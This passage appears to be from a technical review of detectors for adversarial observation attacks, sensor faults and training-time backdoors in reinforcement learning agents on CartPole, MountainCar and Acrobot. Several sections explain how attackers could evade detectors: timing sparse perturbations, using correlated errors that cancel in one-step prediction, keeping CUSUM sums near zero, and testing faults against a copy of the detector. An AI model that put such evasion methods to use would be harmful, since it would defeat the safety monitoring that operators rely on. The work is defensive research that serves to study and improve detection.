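The size of this effect depends on the timing of the attack. Suppose an attacker alters 50 readings in a 500-step episode, never two in a row, and a detector flags every impossible transition, raising 100 alarms. If the label depends only on the next state, 50 alarms count as correct and the other 50 fall among the 450 transitions labelled clean. This gives a false positive rate of 11 percent, even though the detector made no real mistake. If the attacker instead alters 50 readings in a row, only the transition from the last false reading to the next true one counts as a false positive, and the rate falls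 to 0.2 percent. The labels therefore make sparse attacks look harder to detect without false alarms than they are. Experimenters can avoid this by counting a transition as attacked if either of its states is false.

A steady attack causes the opposite problem. Tekgul and Marchal's attacks add one fixed perturbation to every state. If an attacker adds 0.025 to every position in the MountainCar example and leaves the velocity alone, the first false position is off by 0.025. In the next transition, both positions are shifted by the same amount, so the error shrinks to about 0.0002, which comes only from the slightly different slope. The later readings are all false and labelled "attacked", but their transitions look almost normal. A detector that raises an alarm at the first false reading could therefore still have a true positive rate close to zero if the experimenter counts every step.

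### After the attack stops

An attack can leave the agent in a state it would never have reached by itself. A good CartPole agent keeps the pole nearly upright, but after a few false readings the pole may be leaning nine degrees and falling quickly. If the attacker stops then, every later reading is true and labelled clean, but the normal episodes used to train a detector contain no readings like these.

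Majadas and colleagues had this problem with their learned attacker, which drives the agent into unfamiliar states and then stops. Their detector kept raising alarms afterwards, and these counted as false positives. They suggest letting the agent explore more during training, so that the detector learns to treat such states as normal. That would reduce the false alarms but might also make the detector accept some states that are signs of an attack. A detector that checked readings against exact physics would not have this problem, because the pole still falls according to the simulator's equations.

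Whether such an alarm is a mistake depends on the response to it. A human operator would probably want to know that the pole is about to fall, whatever the cause. But an automatic defence could make things worse. Villanueva and colleagues' system, for example, replaces a suspicious state with an average of next states from similar past transitions. If it did this after the attack had stopped, it would replace a correct reading of a falling pole with an estimate drawn from episodes in which the pole was balanced.

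A successful attack soon ends a CartPole episode, so fewer steps after the attack can be mislabelled than in MountainCar, where the car can wander around the valley until time runs out.

Because the three simulators are deterministic after the random start, experimenters could separate these steps with very little extra work. They would run each attacked episode again from the same starting state without the attack, and mark the steps after the last false reading where the two true paths differ. They could then report false alarms on these steps separately from false alarms in episodes without an attack.

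## How does a detector built from normal transitions work, and what did it catch?

Defenders rarely have data from real attacks, and a detector fitted to known attacks may miss new ones. Majadas and colleagues therefore built their detector from clean data alone. It learns what usually happens when the agent acts and raises an alarm when a new transition is too far from anything in that data.

They first ran the trained agent for 200 episodes without an attacker, which produced about 25,000 transitions per task. They then wrote each transition as a list of numbers. For example, the MountainCar step in which a car at rest at −0.5 accelerates right becomes

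τ = (−0.5, 0, 2, −0.49918, 0.00082, −1)

The entries in a transition are the position, velocity, action, next position, next velocity and reward. To measure the distance between two transitions, the detector squares the differences between their entries, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

Instead of keeping all 25,000 examples, the detector summarises them with k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means places k centres among the data, assigns each transition to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. Majadas and colleagues tried 64, 256 and 1,024 clusters. With 1,024, a cluster has about 24 members on average. The radius β of cluster i is the mean distance of its n members from its centre c:

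βᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ d(τⱼ, cᵢ)

When a new transition arrives, the detector finds the nearest cluster centre. If the transition is farther from that centre than the cluster's radius, the detector raises an alarm and the agent stops. The method needs no equations of motion.

### Does a detector need whole transitions?

Majadas and colleagues argue that it does, using a 3×3 maze in which the agent has learned a four-step route to the goal. From step 160, whenever the agent moves up from the bottom-middle square to the centre, an attacker falsifies its observation to show the top-middle square.

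They gave this data to two clustering detectors, one fitted to single states and the other to transitions. Each had one centre for every legitimate state or transition. The state detector's score did not change, because the top-middle square is a normal state, but the transition detector's score rose, because no single move leads there from the bottom-middle square.

The paper's conclusion that detectors of single observations are ineffective in reinforcement learning is broader than the maze supports, because the false reading chosen there is also a genuine state. Such a detector can catch an attack that makes the CartPole pole appear to lean further than it ever does in clean episodes.

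A study of simulated driving provides a counterexample. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues fitted eleven standard anomaly detectors to the internal activations of a driving agent's policy network. The detectors used single steps rather than transitions. At the largest perturbation tested, eight of them had an AUROC of 1.00 against all three attacks, and the lowest score was 0.90.

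Their evidence that detection prevents crashes is weaker. They set the threshold for a 10 percent false positive rate (FPR) and stopped the car at the first alarm. If false alarms are independent, over 98 percent of clean 40-step drives would have at least one false alarm. A stopped car could not crash in this test, so even a detector that raised alarms at random would have reduced the crash rate.

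Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) provide the best comparison of the two approaches on one of the three control tasks, in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten DQN agents on Acrobot and introduced four kinds of fault: noisy readings, readings that dropped to zero, a sudden shift in the readings, and a motor that repeated old commands. They compared each score after the fault began with the score at the same step of a matching clean episode.

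Three detectors that examined single states reached AUROCs of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78. Three that compared the next state with a learned prediction reached between 0.90 and 0.95. One of these still reached 0.94 without being given the agent's actions, so on Acrobot most of the benefit seems to come from comparing successive states.

The gap was much smaller on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, where the simplest state detector reached 0.96 and the best transition detector 0.99. Acrobot's arm swings through a wide range of positions and speeds, so a false reading probably resembles some genuine state more often. These experiments involved faults, though, which are not timed or sized to avoid detection.

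### Detection rates on the three tasks

The table gives the detection rates of Majadas and colleagues' detector with 1,024 clusters and the mean radius as the threshold. They call these rates accuracy, but they appear to be true positive rates (TPRs). The grid world here is a larger, 10×10 maze.

| Task | Uniform attack | Preference-based attack | Value-based attack | Learned attack, aimed at low cost | Learned attack, aimed at damage |
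|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MountainCar | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Acrobot | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Even the lowest rate, 0.61, would be enough to catch a sustained attack quickly. If misses are independent, the chance of missing five attacked transitions in a row is less than 1 percent.

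Majadas and colleagues attribute the low rates in MountainCar to its two variables and to how little attacked transitions differ from normal ones there. They think the learned attacks are easier to detect because these attacks push the agent into parts of the task it rarely visits.

They then measured AUROC by replacing the separate cluster radii with one threshold for all clusters and varying it. More clusters gave better results, and with 1,024 clusters the AUROC was above 0.8 in the grid world and CartPole. The learned attack aimed at damage was generally the easiest to detect. The value-based attack was the next easiest, with an AUROC above 0.8 on every task, although its rule as printed could never trigger in MountainCar or Acrobot. Results were weaker in MountainCar, especially for the uniform attack.

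The paper describes its Acrobot results inconsistently. One passage reports worse AUROCs there, especially for the uniform and preference-based attacks, and explains that even clean transitions lie relatively far from the centres. Another describes strong results, with a success rate above 80 percent.

*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, 2025) also reports high detection scores, with AUROCs above 0.95 against the most damaging attacks in tasks with several agents.

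### The missing false positive rate

The table of detection rates leaves out the false positive rate, but the choice of threshold suggests that it was high. Each cluster's radius is the mean distance of its members from the centre, so some members fall outside it unless all are equally far away. If five clean transitions lie at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the radius is 3 and two of them fall outside it. In a bell-shaped cluster, 42 to 50 percent of members lie beyond the mean distance, depending on the number of dimensions.

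A false positive rate of 40 percent would make the detector unusable as described, because the agent stops at the first alarm. If false alarms were independent, the agent would have a 0.6 percent chance of completing ten clean steps without one.

The grid world is an exception. The authors report zero clustering error there with 512 or more clusters, so every clean transition coincides with a centre and all the radii are zero. A familiar transition still raises no alarm because its distance is also zero. This result does not carry over to the three control tasks because continuous readings almost never repeat exactly.

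Adding clusters makes the mean-radius rule stricter because each cluster fits its training data more tightly. With one cluster per clean transition, every radius would be zero, and almost any new reading in CartPole would raise an alarm. Majadas and colleagues recommend adding clusters when there are too many false positives, which can help when one threshold is set separately and shared by all clusters, but not when the mean radius is used.

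The preference-based attack on Acrobot has a detection rate of 1.00, although it is reported to have a weaker AUROC on that task. If a detector catches every attack at some threshold, its AUROC is at least 1 minus the FPR at that threshold, so an AUROC of 0.8, for example, would imply an FPR of at least 20 percent. The bound doesn't apply exactly here because the table uses separate radii and the AUROC a common threshold. Still, one would expect a perfect detection rate and a mediocre AUROC from a detector that also raises alarms on many clean transitions.

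Majadas and colleagues report the total clustering error, or distortion, for each task. If this is the usual sum of squared distances over 25,000 transitions, we can use it to roughly estimate the typical distance between a clean transition and its cluster centre. The table compares that distance with the largest perturbation they list, assuming that the attacker alters every reading by the maximum amount at once.

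| Task | Typical clean distance | Largest perturbation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.040 | 1.14 | 28 |
| MountainCar | 0.0028 | 0.035 | 12 |
| Acrobot | 0.35 | 0.78 | 2.2 |

By this estimate, attacks should be hardest to distinguish from clean data in Acrobot, yet Acrobot has the highest detection rates of the three control tasks. This is probably because the detector flags many Acrobot transitions, whether or not they were attacked. The estimate also casts doubt on the paper's explanation for the MountainCar results. The largest perturbations there are well outside the normal scatter, so most of the misses probably come from the smaller presets.

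### Raw units

The distance formula sums squared differences without putting the readings on a common scale. In Acrobot, the range of the second angular velocity is about 28 times that of a sine or cosine. An error of 1 percent of the range in that velocity therefore adds about 800 times as much to the squared distance as a 1 percent error in a sine or cosine. A cosine that is off by 0.025 does not stand out against a typical clean distance of 0.35, even if it is physically impossible.

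MountainCar has a similar problem. The action codes 0, 1 and 2 are one unit apart, while the velocity only ranges from −0.07 to 0.07, so separating actions reduces the k-means error more than separating velocities does.

The published distortions suggest that the code doesn't rescale the readings before clustering. With eight clusters, the distortion is about 99,000 in Acrobot and 339 in MountainCar, a ratio of almost 300. Rescaled readings would give much more similar figures.

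### The same idea with a stricter threshold

Two years earlier, Villanueva and colleagues tested several detectors of this kind on the same three tasks and explicitly rescaled the readings. They collected clean transitions over 500 episodes in which the agent took a random action 10 percent of the time, so that the detectors would also accept small departures from its usual path. Their agents learned tables of Q-values instead of neural networks.

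They set the threshold at the least typical clean transition, so no transition in the fitting data raised an alarm. Their "global k-means" detector measured the distance to the nearest cluster centre and used the same threshold for all clusters. Another detector used DBSCAN, a clustering method that here only counts the clean transitions within a fixed distance of the new one.

The table shows the results against their uniform attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of clean steps without an alarm, so 0.5 is chance. Range scaling maps each reading's range in the clean data to 0–1. Z-scores express each reading in standard deviations from its mean.

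| Task | Global k-means, range scaling | Global k-means, z-scores | DBSCAN, range scaling | DBSCAN, z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| MountainCar | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Acrobot | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

Global k-means detected attacks perfectly on MountainCar but performed close to chance on Acrobot, the reverse of their order in the 2024 study. Larger noise may explain the MountainCar result, since the 2022 attacks could shift the car's position by about 0.18, seven times the largest shift in the 2024 study. But the noise on Acrobot's angular velocities was also up to four times as large as in 2024, and k-means still missed most attacks or raised too many false alarms.

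The two Acrobot results are consistent if clean and attacked transitions lie at similar distances from the centres. A low threshold then catches the attacks along with many clean transitions, while a threshold high enough to accept all the clean data misses most attacks. DBSCAN scored 0.97, so the attacks were detectable with another method. The high detection rates from 2024 are therefore poor evidence that attacks are easier to detect on Acrobot than on CartPole.

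Scaling mattered as much as the choice of detector. Villanueva and colleagues suggest that range scaling suits CartPole because a good agent keeps all its readings within a narrow band, so any scaled value outside 0–1 is suspicious. States vary more in the other tasks, where z-scores helped separate common states from rare ones.

These results are somewhat optimistic. The thresholds were set using only clean data, but most detectors were tested with several settings and the best one was reported. A defender who had never seen the attack could not choose settings that way.

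Later work uses less extreme thresholds than the mean. For one of its detectors, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) used the highest score on clean transitions held out from fitting. In their study that included Acrobot, the same researchers used the 95th percentile of separate clean scores for nearly all detectors, and the measured FPRs averaged close to 5 percent. That is still about one false alarm every 20 steps, but the reader knows the FPR that accompanies each detection rate.

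### Repairing the observation after an alarm

Villanueva and colleagues' system replaces a suspicious state with a weighted average of the states that similar past transitions led to, then lets the agent continue, since stopping it is rarely useful in CartPole. The system measures similarity by comparing the previous state, the action and the reward. The printed formula gives the most weight to the *least* similar of these transitions, which may be a misprint.

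To test the detectors alone, the researchers replaced every flagged state with the true one, which gave the figures in the table above. They then ran the complete system with its own repairs and scored it on a scale where 0 means no better than the undefended agent under attack and 1 means as good as the agent without an attack. The scale uses t-scores, which also account for the variability of the rewards, so 0.6 does not mean that the agent regained 60 percent of its lost reward.

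On MountainCar, several detectors scored about 1 against all three attacks. On Acrobot with z-scores, DBSCAN scored 0.62 against the uniform attack and 0.74 against the preference-based one. It scored 1.04 against the value-based attack, which strikes when the arm is near the target height. By then the arm is already moving fast enough to finish without accurate readings.

On CartPole, one detector used a Gaussian mixture, which models the clean data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. It had perfect accuracy against the uniform attack when it received true states as repairs. With the system's own repairs and the same range scaling, its score fell to −1.71, much worse than with no defence. The authors think the model fitted the clean data so tightly that it flagged slightly inaccurate repairs as new attacks.

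In the other failure, no detector scored above 0.12 against the value-based attack on CartPole. This attack alters many readings in a row, so the system has to base each repair on an earlier repair, and the errors build up until detection fails too. When the true states were used as repairs, most of the detectors detected this attack perfectly.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) trains the repair step instead of averaging neighbours. It uses two neural networks that take a simulated robot's recent observations as input. The first reconstructs the latest observation and raises an alarm if any reading differs too much from the reconstruction. The second estimates the true observation, and the policy receives this estimate only after an alarm.

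The second network was trained on recorded clean observations with attacks applied to them, so the robot never had to act under attack and risk a fall. The policy stays unchanged. The reported results are comparable to those of agents trained under attack, with no loss of performance when there is no attacker.

*MDRC* (2026), a method for traffic signals, assumes that another system detects the attack. Its experiments apply the repair directly to attacked observations, so detection errors do not affect the measured quality of the repairs. Villanueva and colleagues similarly measured detection with perfect repairs. Neither test would reveal the failures in CartPole, which arose from the interaction between the detector and the repairs.

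An agent can also be defended without a detector. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which includes experiments on CartPole, considers a set of true states that could have produced a reading. The agent then doesn't need to decide whether the reading is false, but training requires a known upper limit on how far an attacker can shift it.

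## Do detectors of changed physics also detect attacks?

A larger body of research on the same tasks is about detecting faults, such as a drifting sensor or a weakening motor. These detectors raise an alarm when the data become *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning unlike the data used to fit the agent or the detector. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *sensory anomalies*, which change only the observations that reach the agent, from *semantic anomalies*, which change the task's dynamics, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. In CartPole, noise in the reported pole angle is a sensory anomaly and a heavier pole is a semantic one. A hailstorm causes both for a self-driving car, because ice distorts the camera images and makes the road slippery.

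Attacks can also be divided into sensory and semantic anomalies. False readings are sensory. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) counts a change to the agent's action as semantic, because the task then responds differently to the same choice. A false reading looks the same in the data whether a broken sensor or an attacker produced it, so a good fault detector might also be a good attack detector.

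### Unfamiliar states and failed predictions

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used the agent's uncertainty as the anomaly score on their altered versions of CartPole. Their best method trained several DQNs from different random weights and measured how much the networks' Q-values differed for the same observation. Such networks tend to agree only on familiar observations. The highest AUROC was 0.993, with the pole length set to 2 instead of 0.5, but that was the best of five trials, which averaged 0.883. They tested detection only on versions where the trained agent failed, which are presumably the easiest to recognise.

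This score doesn't compare consecutive states, so it will probably miss a false reading whose value was common in training. The state detector missed such readings in Majadas and colleagues' maze.

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) trained recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier readings, to predict the next reading, using 10,000 clean episodes per task. The networks make several predictions, and the anomaly score is the average gap between these and the actual reading. On CartPole, the AUROC averaged 0.98 for four kinds of sensor fault and 0.84 for four changes to the dynamics, such as wind or different gravity. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one helped detect a slowly drifting sensor but made it harder to detect one that had shut down.

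The alarms were less useful than one would expect from these AUROCs. On CartPole, the detector raised an alarm on 16 to 17 percent of normal steps, or about 80 times in a clean 500-step episode. It took five steps on average to detect a sensor fault, but random alarms at the same rate would take only about six. Danesh and Fern themselves want false alarm rates to fall by orders of magnitude.

Some of their faults may also have been very easy to detect. One of their CartPole faults is random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If these figures are in the same units as the readings, adding this noise to the pole angle would push over 90 percent of readings past the failure limit of 0.21 radians, and a simple range check would catch them.

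### PEDM: comparing the next state with a thousand guesses

Haider and colleagues' detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), consists of five neural networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the clean transitions. Given the current state and action, each network outputs a bell-shaped distribution for every reading in the next state. PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network and calculates the mean squared error between each of these 1,000 predictions and the next state it observes. The anomaly score is the smallest of these errors.

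In the earlier MountainCar example, an attacker reports a position of −0.48918 instead of −0.49918. If the closest guess is almost exactly right, the reported position differs from it by 0.01 and the velocity matches. The average of the two squared errors is then 0.00005, compared with close to zero for a clean reading.

PEDM uses the smallest error, so one accurate prediction is enough for a transition to count as normal. Haider and colleagues found that this worked better than using the mean, median or largest error.

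In their tests, a disturbance began at a random moment and lasted until the end of the episode. Minor disturbances changed masses or actions by 1 percent, and severe ones by up to 100 percent. On CartPole, PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.55 for minor disturbances and 0.96 for severe ones. Another detector, which measured the distance to the nearest clean transitions much like the clustering detectors of Majadas and colleagues and Villanueva and colleagues, had an AUROC of only 0.65 for severe disturbances. This suggests that a learned model of the physics works better than a memory of past transitions, at least for detecting changes in dynamics. However, this version of CartPole runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine for robotics, and differs from the Gym task in having five state values and a push of adjustable strength.

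Haider and colleagues consider it acceptable to miss minor disturbances because the agent's reward hardly fell, but their results show that a disturbance can be both harmful and hard to detect. The severe disturbances that PEDM detected well on CartPole reduced the reward by only 2 percent. In a separate test with Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, a drifting sensor reduced the CartPole reward by 6 percent, from 500 to 468, and PEDM's AUROC was only 0.57.

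### DEXTER and DEEDEE: looking at ten steps at once

Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, calculates statistics on the last ten values of each reading rather than predicting the next state. These statistics include the minimum, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are 794 of them per reading.

DEXTER then passes the statistics for each reading to an *isolation forest*, a set of random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the clean data at random values until the points are separated. An unusual point tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score. DEXTER averages the scores over all readings.

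DEEDEE keeps the ten-step window and the isolation forests but uses only two statistics. One is the mean of the ten values. The other measures how similar the latest value, x₁₀, is to the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (x₁₀ − xᵢ)²

Here s and σ are constants. If the reading has barely changed, d is close to zero and k is close to s. A sudden jump makes d large and k small. On another task, Aljaafari and colleagues trained DEEDEE in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

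Nasvytis and colleagues ran DEXTER and PEDM on Haider and colleagues' disturbances. The table shows the AUROCs on CartPole.

| Disturbance | PEDM, minor | PEDM, severe | DEXTER, minor | DEXTER, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action multiplied by a constant | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Noise added to the action | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Constant added to the action | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
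| Changed masses | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| External force on the pole | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

PEDM improves as the disturbance grows, as expected, but DEXTER gets worse in every row. Nasvytis and colleagues explain that DEXTER needs a longer stretch of data. That would explain a slow response to severe disturbances, but not a better score on minor ones.

A more likely explanation is the way they calculated the AUROC. They reported either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever was larger, so a published 0.76 may have been an AUROC of 0.24. That would mean the anomaly scores were mostly *lower* during the disturbance.

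Haider and colleagues had already found such low values on CartPole. An isolation forest, the kind of model inside DEXTER, had an AUROC of 0.23 on their minor disturbances. The agent spends the first steps of an episode moving to a stable position, and these steps are rare in the clean data, so they looked more abnormal than anything after the disturbance began. Subtracting 0.23 from 1 gives 0.77, which is very close to DEXTER's scores for minor disturbances.

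DEEDEE's results also support this. Aljaafari and colleagues reported results for these disturbances on Pusher, a simulated robot arm, but not on CartPole. DEEDEE's AUROC is identical for the minor and severe versions of action noise (0.84), a constant added to the action (0.85) and an external force (0.84). Since the score stays the same when the disturbance becomes many times larger, DEEDEE is probably responding to something else.

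There is also some evidence against this explanation. When Mittag and colleagues ran fifteen detectors on clean episodes and labelled the later steps as abnormal, eight of them, including PEDM but not DEXTER, appeared to detect an anomaly. Their tasks did not include CartPole, so only the AUROCs before subtraction could settle the matter. Until then, DEXTER's apparent advantage on minor disturbances is poor evidence that it would detect small attacks.

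### Why correlated noise defeats one-step prediction

DEXTER's results are more convincing for noise that is correlated over time. For example, a smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors in consecutive images.

Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents on tasks with independent noise. At a random moment in each test episode, they switched to correlated noise of the same size, in which each error depended on either the previous one or the one before that. They added the noise to either the readings or the true state. Aljaafari and colleagues later ran DEEDEE on the same tests. The table gives the range of AUROCs on CartPole across three noise levels and both kinds of correlation.

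| Where the noise enters | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings (sensory) | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.84–0.96 |
| True state (semantic) | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.77–0.87 |

PEDM fails because it compares only neighbouring readings. Two errors of nearly the same size almost cancel, so the transition between the readings looks normal, as in the steady attack on MountainCar described earlier.

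How much cancels depends on the correlation. Write nₜ for the noise at step t, σ for its standard deviation and ρ for the correlation between neighbouring steps. If the dynamics model takes each reading at face value, the noise adds roughly nₜ₊₁ − nₜ to the prediction error. The standard deviation of this difference is

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

For independent noise, ρ is 0 and the result is 1.41σ. With a correlation of 0.95, which Nasvytis and colleagues use as an illustration, the result falls to 0.32σ. The prediction errors therefore shrink when the anomaly begins, and would not trigger a detector that looks for large errors. If each noise value depends only on the one two steps earlier, neighbouring values are uncorrelated and the result stays at 1.41σ.

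Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise although neither of its statistics measures correlation. A simple explanation is that correlated errors shift the mean more than independent ones do. Independent errors partly cancel over ten steps, so their mean has a standard deviation of 0.32σ. With a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring steps, the errors hardly cancel and the standard deviation of the mean is 0.92σ. If each error depends on the one two steps earlier, it is 0.68σ. This fits the CartPole results for noisy readings, where DEEDEE did better at all three noise levels when neighbouring errors were correlated than when each error depended on the one two steps earlier.

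The opening phase of an episode is unlikely to explain these results. Nasvytis and colleagues also used an artificial task whose observations were pure noise, so there was no pole to steady. On this task, DEXTER reached 0.89 and 0.83 on the two kinds of correlation, while PEDM stayed at chance.

This matters for attacks because an attacker can easily produce correlated errors. Tekgul and Marchal's attack adds the same perturbation to every state, so its errors have the maximum correlation of 1. Nasvytis and colleagues warn that ignoring correlated noise leaves a system open to attacks that spread over many steps. They suggest running a detector like DEXTER alongside one like PEDM.

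### CUSUM: adding up small deviations

A detector can also use past data by accumulating its anomaly scores. The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. In Nasvytis and colleagues' version, the running sum S changes at each step as follows:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Here Aₜ is the current anomaly score and Ā is the average score on clean data. Scores above the average raise the sum and scores below it lower the sum, though never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

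In this invented example, the clean average is 0.40, the threshold for the sum is 0.50, and an attack begins at step 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Running sum | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

A detector that compared each score separately with a threshold of 0.60 would never raise an alarm. CUSUM raises one at step 8, after a delay of four steps.

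Nasvytis and colleagues aim for false alarms in 1 percent of clean episodes, so they set the threshold at a value that the running sum exceeds in only 1 percent of clean calibration episodes. In the printed algorithm, the sum can fall below zero during calibration but not during the test, so it can climb higher in the test. If the clean scores vary independently, the actual false alarm rate would be about 2 percent. The code may differ from the printed algorithm.

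CUSUM accumulates anomaly scores, so it can only detect disturbances that affect the score. Under severe action scaling in CartPole, PEDM with CUSUM detected the disturbance after 1.7 steps on average, compared with 50 for DEXTER with CUSUM. DEXTER with CUSUM was faster on correlated noise in the readings, needing between 13 and 23 steps, while PEDM with CUSUM needed between 79 and 199.

### Does the direction of time help?

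Mittag and colleagues' own detector, ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility), uses two neural networks. One estimates how likely the next state is, given the current state and action. The other estimates how likely the current state is, given the next state and the same action. ACTI subtracts the logarithm of the second likelihood from the logarithm of the first, compares the result with its usual value at the same step of clean episodes, and averages the deviations over the last 20 steps. Some normal transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and the subtraction was meant to cancel this difficulty.

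On Acrobot, ACTI's AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.90 for PEDM, 0.83 for DEXTER and 0.60 for CUSUM applied directly to the readings. Across six tasks, ACTI had about the same AUROC without its backward network and raised alarms two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this forward-only version over the full one.

Averaging was more useful. For disturbances of medium severity, extending the average from one step to 20 raised the AUROC over all six tasks from 0.93 to 0.97, but also increased the detection delay from two steps to six.

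One of the Acrobot faults reduced the arm's movement only when the agent chose one particular action. Because this fault came and went, it resembled an attack more than the others did. No detector had an AUROC above 0.65 on it.

The labels explain part of this failure. Every step after the fault began was labeled abnormal, including steps where the agent chose an action the fault did not affect. If the fault affected 30 percent of steps, a detector that was perfect on those and no better than chance on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.65.

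### What an attacker can choose

None of these six studies tested an attacker. Except in Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's altered versions of CartPole, the faults begin once, at a random or preset step, and last until the episode ends. The experimenters also fix the size of each fault in advance.

Fault tests are still necessary because an attacker can imitate a fault. Anyone who can alter a sensor reading can make it drift slowly, so a detector that misses a harmful drift will also miss an attacker who copies it. This applies only to faults the attacker can produce. Someone who controls the readings can't change gravity, so a detector that misses changes in gravity might still be useful against that attacker.

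Passing a fault test doesn't show that a detector will catch attacks, partly because an attacker chooses when to strike. DEXTER and DEEDEE compute statistics over ten steps at a time, and an attack on one or two of those steps may hardly change them. CUSUM has a similar weakness when it includes a safeguard against false alarms. For example, Danesh and Fern subtract a small extra amount at every step so that the sum doesn't creep upwards in clean data.

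Suppose this amount is 0.05 in the CUSUM example. An attacked step with a score of 0.51 then adds 0.06 to the sum, and an average clean step removes 0.05. If the attacker raises the score on only one step in three, the sum keeps returning to zero and the detector is unlikely to raise an alarm. A permanent fault with the same score would cause an alarm after nine steps.

The attacker also chooses the size and direction of each change, and can wait until two Q-values are nearly equal before shifting the reading just far enough to reverse their order. A 1 percent change in the pole's mass, by contrast, does not systematically push the agent towards wrong actions. So Haider and colleagues' argument that undetected disturbances are harmless doesn't apply to attacks, even where it holds for faults.

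A detector's average performance over faults is also a poor guide to its worst case. If it catches 99 of 100 equally likely faults, it will catch the next fault 99 percent of the time, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can try all 100 in a simulator and use the one it misses.

A direct test would compare faults and attacks that reduce the agent's reward by the same amount, using one CartPole agent, one detector and one false positive rate. If the detector caught far fewer attacks than faults, the difference would show how much its success at detecting faults depended on their being unplanned. PEDM's code is public, Majadas and colleagues have described their attacks, and CartPole is small enough that the experiment would take little computing time.

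## Can these tasks test for backdoors planted during training?

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in the policy during training, and it stays hidden until its trigger appears. Someone who falsifies a sensor reading has to exploit a weakness the policy already has, such as two nearly equal Q-values.

A defender can look for a backdoor at three points. Before using a downloaded agent, a company can inspect its network or try to trigger a backdoor in a simulator. An operator can monitor the running agent for the trigger or for the strange action that follows it. Whoever trains the agent can check the stored transitions and rewards for tampering. The harm from false alarms differs at each point. Rejecting a clean network wastes one training run, while a monitor's false alarms can interrupt the agent several times in one episode.

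### Backdoors on small tasks and on robots

The most extensive evidence on the three tasks comes from *Angel or Demon*, a 2026 study by Ma and colleagues. It examines whether *plasticity interventions*, techniques that help a network keep learning during long training, make backdoors stronger or weaker, but it does not test detectors.

Ma and colleagues defined 47 backdoor tasks, each of which pairs one or more triggers with the actions they should cause. They combined these with four published attacks, 13 training set-ups and three random seeds, and added the backdoor either during the original training or to a finished agent, for a total of 14,664 cases. Nineteen of the tasks, and therefore 5,928 of the cases, use CartPole, MountainCar or Acrobot.

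The study has two main measures. The *attack success rate* is the share of trigger appearances at which the policy chooses the attacker's action. *Benign performance* is the agent's score without the trigger, rescaled so 0 matches a random policy and 1 a target score. In one CartPole example, the agent scored 498 out of 500 without the trigger and 8 with it. The pole falls after about nine steps if the agent always pushes the cart the same way, so 8 is close to the worst possible score.

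In the examples for the other two tasks, the agent scored 97 on Acrobot and 9,892 on MountainCar without the trigger, but the standard rewards on those tasks never add up to more than zero. Ma and colleagues must have used different rewards while keeping the task names.

The table gives the average results without any intervention. The classic control column also includes Pendulum, and the robotic tasks are three simulated robots.

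| | Classic control | Robotic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, backdoor added during training | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Benign performance, backdoor added during training | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Attack success, backdoor added to a finished agent | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Benign performance, backdoor added to a finished agent | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Trained agents look far more vulnerable on classic control than on the robots, but part of this gap comes from how vulnerability is measured. CartPole has only two actions, so an agent that ignored the trigger could still often choose the attacker's action. On the robots, an action counts as a match only if it is within 0.05 of the attacker's choice.

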